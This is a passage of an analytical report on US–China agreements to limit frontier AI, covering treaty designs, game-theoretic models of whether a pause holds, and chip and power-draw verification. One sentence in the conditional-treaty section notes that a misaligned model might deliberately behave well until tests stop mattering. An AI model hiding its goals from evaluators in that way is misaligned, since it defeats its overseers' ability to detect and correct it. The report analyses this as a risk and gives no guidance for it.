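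The obvious alternative is to stop development and not resume it. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S and takes it seriously, but expects it to collapse within a decade or so. Arms control agreements often collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, ranks the deal breaking down as a bigger risk than a secret project. Someone who expects an agreement to last, or who doubts that expert-level AI would help much with alignment, should prefer Plan S.

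Plan A is also vague about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how governments would monitor everyone's chips but contains no decision procedures. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff who distrusted each other coordinated daily. That comparison reasonably illustrates how officials might work together, but it doesn't explain what happens if Beijing wants to raise the ceiling and Washington doesn't.

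### A treaty that waits for danger

A conditional treaty might never stop the development of any model. Under the version that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, the world's AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would agree on a compute threshold. Developers of models above it would have to pass audits of their security and management, and let the institutes examine the models at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause its development. The rules would ideally cover military models too.

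Governments that disagree about how close the danger is could all sign a conditional treaty. According to the South China Morning Post article, some company heads expect AGI within two or three years while sceptics think it could take a decade, and the sceptics would lose little under such a treaty if they are right.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI is an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A high score doesn't prove danger either, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes would therefore get many ambiguous results, and a government with a lot of money at stake would have a strong incentive to interpret them as signs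 of safety.

Making developers prove that a model is safe would help. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core, and the institutes could ask AI companies to meet a similar figure. But nobody yet knows how to calculate that risk for a frontier model. Kokotajlo adds that a capable model with the wrong goals might deliberately behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case the tests would not reveal those goals.

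Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which is much more intrusive.

### Narrow rules

The least demanding agreements forbid particular uses of AI without restricting training. The best-known example is the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their full agreement that begins with more rules of this kind. The two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs.

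Such rules could make it less likely that a false alarm or a faulty system starts a war, which is reason enough to have them. But they do very little about AGI, because a company could follow all of them and still train a system it could not control.

### Which dangers each design removes

The table compares the designs on the four dangers from Chinese AI, on the assumption that both countries comply.

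| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Conditional treaty | Narrow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Very unlikely during the halt | Less likely, though both countries build AGI | Less likely if tests reveal the danger | No real effect |
| Permanent dominance | Very unlikely during the halt | Less likely, since neither country gets far ahead | Little effect | Little effect |
| Misuse of downloaded models | Stops stronger ones, leaves old ones | Stops new frontier weights, leaves old ones | Stops models that fail their tests | Little effect |
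| Reckless racing | Ends | Slows greatly | Continues up to the danger line | Continues |
| What stays legal | Existing models, small runs, most specialised AI | Commercial AI up to top-expert level | Everything the institutes accept | All training |
| Existing models | Run freely, with little further training | Keep running | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |

The designs differ most clearly in how they handle dominance. A conditional treaty does little to prevent it because the institutes would check whether a model is safe, and a perfectly obedient model could pass even if an ambitious government controlled it. Plan A addresses dominance by keeping the two countries' AI equal, but equal AI doesn't guarantee equal power. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would be nine times larger relative to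 China's after ten years. Plan A therefore also needs to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

The MIRI draft is weakest on existing models, which people could keep using. It would cap further training of each one at 10^23 FLOP, which an update on the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro would very probably exceed. The cap would keep these models roughly as capable as they were when the agreement began.

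That is reassuring only if the models are harmless at that point. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that simply running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Coding agents have taken over a great deal of programming work since then, and a halt that began in 2027 would leave models in use that are much better at AI research than those of 2025. Inspectors would have to check what people were asking their models to do, which Scher and colleagues thought might become impossible if governments waited too long.

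So the third premise holds best for a strict halt, but the halt has to come early. Plan A and the conditional treaty would make a catastrophe less likely, but Plan A also depends on containing AGI, and the conditional treaty on recognising danger.

### Countries that do not sign

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind the other 190 or so countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years, though reaching superintelligence from there might take much longer.

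The draft agreement relies mainly on controlling the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print them. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, but under the same monitoring as everyone else. Joining would be the only way to own large numbers of AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

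The same terms apply to countries that leave. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, so this clause might not stop a determined government. It would at least make clear what the other members were entitled to do.

Taiwan needs separate treatment because Beijing does not accept it as a state. It does not count as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

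Plan A relies more on rewards. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little say in the decisions. Astral Codex Ten considers even this generous, since no other country can do much with AI by itself. That seems to underrate Taiwan and the Netherlands, because neither power could control the supply of new chips without them. Rodriguez and Cox report that the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip industry.

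Scholefield and colleagues favour trade as an incentive in a conditional treaty. Members could refuse to trade AI products with countries that don't enforce the same standards. If the United States and China both did this, few countries could afford to stay out. This would work well on governments that want to sell AI, but less well on a government that wants it for its army.

### When better algorithms outgrow the ceiling

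A ceiling on compute gets weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a ceiling of 10^24 in a little over five years. About four years later it would fit under 10^22, the threshold below which nobody would have to report it.

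Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Much larger reductions may be possible, since people learn from far less data than AI models do. A participant in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of a single H100 chip. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, limits on large clusters would be useless. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute have been rare, and saw no reason an agreement would make them more common.

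A ceiling on training would not cover some improvements. A model often gives better answers when it reasons for longer, and because this doesn't change its weights, the extra computation doesn't count as training.

One response is to keep lowering the threshold. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, governments would review it at least once a year, and other researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues think every couple of months would be better. But a threshold that keeps falling eventually covers ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

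That is why they would restrict research too. They point out that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Such restrictions have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and in 1975 biologists agreed among themselves not to perform certain experiments with DNA. Still, a small team with common hardware could work on a new kind of AI in secret, and the team would be much harder to find than a data centre.

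Plan A also slows work on algorithms but lets the number of chips grow, on the grounds that a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic objected that the plan still lets researchers publish their findings, which is how most progress in AI has spread. A member of the project answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant would instead cut the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

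A compute ceiling may slow algorithmic progress by itself, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. One commenter claimed, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Nobody has deliberately tried to slow a field like this, so any figure for the combined effect is a guess. If the restrictions cut the yearly algorithmic gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, today's frontier model would take about 14 years to fit under MIRI's ceiling instead of five. That is longer than all of Plan A, but it might still fall short of the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment could take.

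## Why each country might keep or break a mutual pause

A strict halt would remove most of the danger from Chinese AI for as long as both countries kept it. The fourth premise is that they would have reason to keep it, because each gains more from a limit than from a race. But a country might gain even more by racing in secret while the other paused, and in that case the pause is unlikely to last.

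In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this trap is called a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat if they follow their own interest, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. People usually have something like this in mind when they say that China will build AGI if America doesn't.

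In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the dilemma as a pause between a leading country and a following one. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but readers can use them to see which assumptions a lasting pause depends on.

### Four outcomes

In Gan's model, each government either pauses or keeps advancing. A breakout occurs when one of them secretly or suddenly advances beyond the limit. Survival is worth 1 to a government, and complete strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, worth 2. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. The value of an outcome to a country is the chance of survival times the combined value of survival and its expected share of control, minus 0.8 if it develops AI or 0.2 if it pauses.

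| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So without monitoring, both countries race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

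The prisoner's dilemma depends on the values assigned to survival and control, and Gan says no evidence guides them. If a government valued survival at 4 and control at 1, a breakout would be worth 3.2 and a mutual pause 3.85, so the government would have no reason to cheat. If the other country raced, waiting would be worth 3.0 and joining in 1.9. The dilemma therefore describes governments that care much more about who controls the future than about surviving under someone else's control. That preference is an assumption about governments rather than a fact about AI, though plenty of governments have behaved that way.

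### How much monitoring would deter cheating

An agreement is credible if each party has reason to keep it, even without goodwill, given what the others can see and do. In Gan's model, the agreement depends on the threat that a country that catches the other cheating will restart its own programme, returning both to the race. The threat is believable because, once a country has discovered the cheating, it gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

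A country has to detect a breakout and act before the other side's gain becomes decisive. The response window is the time it has to do both. Gan starts with 12 months for both countries.

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the length of the window in months. If discoveries come at random, the chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−mw). An unnoticed cheat gets 3.2, while one that the other country catches gets 1.0. Cheating is no better than cooperating when

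e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This holds when e^(−mw) is at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68, so monitoring needs only about a 32 per cent chance of exposing a breakout in time. With a 12-month window, a discovery rate of 0.032 per month is enough. At that rate, a breakout would go unnoticed for 31 months on average.

The countries also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that it lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. Before monitoring, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. For an agreement to be credible, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must therefore lower each country's payoff by no more than it gains from cooperating. At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring takes away 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

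A 32 per cent chance of detection means that a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Neither government would attempt one if both calculated as the governments in Gan's model do, but the odds matter a great deal if a leader underestimates the chance of discovery or likes to gamble. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 discoveries a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for exposes just under half of breakouts, which is weak protection for an agreement meant to prevent the end of humanity.

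### Why the response window shrinks

The two countries can stop improving their models while chip factories keep running. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, its speed then doubles about once a year. A secret programme that starts in the second year of a pause has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it needs less time to get ahead.

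In Gan's model, the following country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, or adopting techniques the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows. Closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is slow at first but speeds up as its compute grows.

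| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A pause stops being worth its monitoring costs when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. The gap between the two countries' models is the same then as at the start, so anyone who tracked only the models would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

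Month 18.9 is far short of the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last. The date also varies considerably with the assumptions. It would be month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six, and month 14.8 if a country needed a month to restart its programme after discovering a breakout. The general speed of AI progress matters much less. Doubling the time AI needs to advance from automating programming to surpassing human scientists moves the date only to month 19.1.

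Growing compute shortens the window, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep it open. Plan A does not freeze chip stocks, which makes its pause harder to sustain. However, freezing them would be a much larger economic sacrifice, and the chip industry would fight it.

Gan's window also depends on the assumption that being overtaken is itself a decisive loss. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause. But the leader restarts with more compute and, in month 39.6, still becomes the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout by the follower is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack. If only finishing first matters, China would gain much less from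 cheating than the baseline implies.

The United States could cheat too, and Gan assumes that China would always have 12 months to respond. But extra chips would also help an American breakout. If that breakout became decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, China's window to respond would shrink faster than America's, and the pause would stop being worth keeping in month 12.4.

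### Rivals that are nearly equal

By Raschka's measure, China trails by about three months, half the lag that Gan assumes in the model. In the simplest version of Gan's formula, which holds the follower's own research speed constant, halving the gap cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. A pause would then begin with a window of about eight months, not much more than the 6.9 it needs.

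Similar compute also shortens the window. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times the baseline amount of monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. China isn't in that position for now because it is short of chips.

If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The pause is not worth starting if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but if it takes 12 months, the pause is worth keeping until month 12.4.

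If Chinese leaders want to catch up before they start talks, as Soviet leaders did, they will be ready to negotiate at about the time a pause becomes hardest to keep.

### What would make a pause last longer

Cheaper monitoring would help most to sustain a pause. If its cost fell by half, both countries would have reason to keep a 36-month pause until month 31.8, when too little time would remain for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. An agreement would become possible even with a follower that had as much compute as the leader. If the cost doubled, the pause would not be worth starting.

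The agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let each check that the other is doing it. Without this requirement, Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower matched the leader's effort, the risk of catastrophe associated with a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the payoff table lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase keeps the pause worthwhile until month 25.5.

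Matched research makes keeping the pause more attractive without making a breakout safer or more profitable, because a country benefits from the research only while it complies. Checking the research would make monitoring more expensive, but the pause would still last longer than in the baseline if the increase were no more than 27 per cent.

Slowing the follower is the only measure the leader can take alone. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity to 13.3. Gan treats better protection of algorithms as a way to reduce diffusion, and hardware restrictions as a way to slow the follower's own research. On these figures, preventing theft and distillation would help a pause somewhat more than tightening chip controls. But the figures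 depend on the 81 per cent share attributed to diffusion, which Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's estimates of lead and catch-up times rather than measured.

Slowing China also might not help at all. A country that expects to do badly in a race also expects a smaller share of control under a pause that preserves its inferior position, which makes a successful breakout more tempting. If the leader expected 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the pause would stop being worth keeping in month 10.8. At 60 per cent, this would happen in month 2.9. Gan calculates the two effects separately and does not estimate which is larger. Amodei's combination of chip controls and a negotiated speed limit could therefore give Washington more time to respond to a Chinese breakout while giving Beijing more reason to attempt one.

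### When cheating would not pay even if nobody noticed

This all assumes that a successful breakout is attractive, which depends on how dangerous the government considering it thinks it is. In the baseline, a lone breakout carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. For a chance *p*, its value is (1 − p) × 5 − 0.8, which falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *p* is 34 per cent. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, a government that thinks the risk is higher than that does better by keeping the pause, even if it is certain it would not be caught.

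The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a game of mutual assurance, in which each country wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. But a mutual pause is now an equilibrium too, and both countries prefer it to mutual racing.

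A country that fears the technology more needs less assurance that the other will pause. Suppose that development carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, whether one country does it or both do. Pausing is then worth 2.5 if the other country also pauses and 0.4 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 2.2 or 1.0. A country should pause if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above two thirds. If development carries a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, that threshold falls to 13 per cent, so two governments that both feared the technology this much could keep an agreement with very little monitoring.

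*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a similar model in which each country chooses between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating makes a country more likely to finish first but makes the resulting AGI more dangerous for both. If the expected gain from being first outweighs the added danger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger outweighs the gain, both countries can settle on normal development, though they can still end up racing if each expects the other to.

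*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the threshold as a probability. Let *W* be the benefit of winning and *D* the harm of doom, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If the other side has paused, building is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below W ÷ (W + D). The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. These figures are much lower than the 34 per cent in Gan's model because Gan assigns catastrophe a value of zero rather than a large loss.

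This formula does not include the harm of losing the race. Fear of Chinese domination can explain why the United States would race if China were racing, but not why it would break a pause that China was keeping. The weak point is the size of *W*. One commenter on the post observed that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, and that a leader who expected superintelligence to prevent his own death from old age might well value winning that highly.

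People who want America to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, if this is true, the race is also likely to cause a great-power war or a loss of control, so the two countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This argument does not work against someone who thinks that superintelligence would be both decisive and easy to control.

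### Why the follower is harder to persuade

The two countries need not reach the threshold together. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that each choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race with a 15 per cent risk of losing control. If the two are equal and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that each will keep a mutual moratorium once it considers loss of control 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about nine times as bad, each would stop even if the other kept going. (These figures assume that a small advantage in capability usually decides the race.)

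If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, it will keep a mutual moratorium as long as loss of control is at least 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. For the laggard, the threshold is 2.8 times. The leader can pause and still expect to win, but the laggard's best chance of overtaking is to race while the leader is being careful. With a larger lead, it can even make sense for the leader to pause while the laggard races.

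So an agreement is likely to depend more on Chinese fears than on American ones. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, but most of their evidence comes from American and British open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Whether Chinese leaders share this fear is a separate question that can't be answered with a model.

Repeated dealings normally encourage cooperation, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. Gan's model leaves this out and treats each review of the pause as a separate decision, which may make it too pessimistic. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event, after which there may be no chance to punish anyone. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, because the rewards of patience have less time to accumulate.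 Both models support an early agreement, although for different reasons.

### How fear can weaken deterrence

Fear of catastrophe makes a government less willing to cheat on a pause, but also less willing to retaliate if its rival cheats. Gan's payoff table uses fairly mild risks, but in the AI Futures Project scenario that supplies the rest of the model, unrestrained development by the leading country has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and Gan calculates 80 per cent when both countries race. A government that believed these figures and discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its threat to resume racing would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter a rival that knew this.

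Safety research during the pause makes a race easier to survive, so the threat to race becomes believable after about six months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. Both countries would therefore have to trust each other for the first six months, and the agreement would then be credible for only about four. If the leader's unrestrained development instead carried a 25 per cent risk, the threat would be believable from the start, but the pause would be worth so little that the cost of monitoring would end it almost immediately.

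The most dangerous combination is one government that fears AGI and another that is confident about it. The fearful government will hesitate to retaliate, so the other can cheat without much fear of the consequences. If both are afraid, neither wants to break the pause. An agreement therefore needs the two governments to hold fairly similar views of the danger, which gives joint research on the risks a practical purpose.

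The 75 per cent figure is a judgement made for a worked example, not an estimate from data, and other assumptions matter just as much. Gan finds that a 24-month mutual pause would lower the global risk from 80 to 7 per cent, but only if the first country to complete its development removes the danger from the other's AI. If each country has to complete its own development, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent. In that case, a pause achieves very little if the two countries then restart separate projects, unless both have learned to build such systems safely.

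### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

Monitoring shows each country how far the other has progressed, as well as whether it is cheating. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how such knowledge affects a race with no agreement. In its model, two states each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The faster state is more likely to win, and if the winner has neglected safety, the resulting disaster may harm both.

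The most important quantity in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Neither state gains much by cutting corners when decisiveness is low, because luck matters a lot, but both are strongly tempted to do so when it is high and a slight advantage settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that technology races become more decisive as the goal gets closer. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, but secrecy and haste followed once a bomb looked achievable.

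Learning how close a rival is can make a state either more or less careful. States compete less when they find they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but they cut safety drastically when they find they are close. In most cases the reassuring effect is stronger, so openness lowers the risk, but in a highly decisive race secrecy is safer.

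The missile race of the 1950s shows how ignorance of a rival's strength can do harm. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build up its own force, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and rushed to catch up.

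The AI race looks more like the dangerous case, since the two countries are close and many people expect a small lead to be decisive. The model does not cover agreements, so it is not a reason to forgo inspections during a pause. But it suggests that inspections could make the race more reckless if the pause collapsed, because each country would know exactly how close the other was. Inspectors would reveal less if they confirmed only that training had stopped, without reporting how capable the AI systems were.

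Faster detection has its own drawback. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose research could end in a disaster that destroys both, and note that the model may also apply to countries. Each company weighs the growth in profits from further research against the risk. If another month of research would raise all its future profits by 5 per cent but carry a 3 per cent chance of disaster, a company continues even if its rival has stopped. If the chance is 6 per cent, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

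Companies that see each other's decisions immediately stop at or before the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If they learn of those decisions too slowly, a company that stops could wait a long time for its rival to notice and follow. Both may then keep going until a disaster happens, even though both would prefer to stop together.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is very low, both race until disaster occurs. If trust is high, two sensible companies almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse. Each company would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes it less risky to wait for that confirmation, so both may wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

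An American offer to pause once China has verifiably paused, or the same offer from China, would leave each country waiting for the other. A treaty can avoid this by setting a single date for both to stop, with inspectors already in place.

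## Whether cheating could be detected

In Gan's model, a pause is worth keeping if each country has about a one in three chance of exposing the other's breakout in time. Even those odds may be hard to reach, because the government hiding a breakout would have money, secrecy laws and perhaps a year to prepare.

Most proposals focus on chips. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale AI development needs big physical installations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives inspectors three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. The eight earlier proposals it compares focus mostly on the monitored facilities. MIRI's draft agreement adds a fourth problem because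 it also bans some research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, since a government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught. The paper describes six layers of checks, each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could start with little preparation. The first three, which are technical, need much more research before they could stop a determined government.

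### Where the chips are

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. Besides the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. Someone might steal chips in transit, but probably not enough to fill a large data centre.

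Existing chips are harder to find because many changed hands before anyone tracked them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. With more work, investigators could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

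A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres covers just 15 per cent of the chips, although it includes only large sites that public sources can confirm.

Plan A is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it predicts that the two governments would track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly in giant data centres and otherwise through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's chips would be missing instead of a million. Governments that can demand sales records should do better than researchers who rely on public data, but nobody has yet attempted such a count.

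Better records would help even without a treaty. CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. It also proposed that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. For example, the chip could answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby.

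### What declared data centres are doing

The operator of a monitored data centre has to declare what the chips are doing, and inspectors have to confirm that the declaration is true and complete without learning the company's secrets. A company that let a rival's inspectors copy its model would give away the product of an enormous investment.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one solution. Devices attached to the network record the data passing between chips. The operator keeps the records and gives the inspectors only a signed "hash" of each one, a short code that won't match if the record is altered. The inspectors then choose some records at random, and the operator enters them into a sealed computing facility that both sides have examined. The facility repeats the calculations and reports only whether they match what the operator declared.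 Because the operator can't predict which records the inspectors will choose, it has to keep them all accurate.

Such devices are cheapest to install on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their initial cost would be less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's. Recording the traffic inside the data centre is harder because there is much more of it. The technology is still at an early stage, and the device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is a schematic design.

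Chips could also keep logs of their own activity. Inspectors would learn the most from these logs, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese officials would have to believe that Nvidia had not built in a way to deceive or spy on them, and American officials would need similar confidence in Huawei. Baker and colleagues add that some existing chips might be too insecure to use and would need replacing.

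Power sensors avoid much of this problem because they sit outside the chip. Training repeats a cycle of calculation followed by an update to the model, and this cycle leaves a distinctive pattern in the electric current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of current from chips running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software could tell training from other work 97 per cent of the time, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training. A detector hardened against disguises still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases, even though the particular disguise was new to it.

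Inspectors cannot anticipate every way of disguising banned training, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the samples of banned training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the experiment used a small model on a single chip, and it depended on a clean initial recording. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves, but this won't expose every corrupted recording.

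Inspectors are more likely to get a power meter on a whole building than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating together and then exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also made training take about two to four times as much computation.

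These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how tightly such readings can limit hidden computation.

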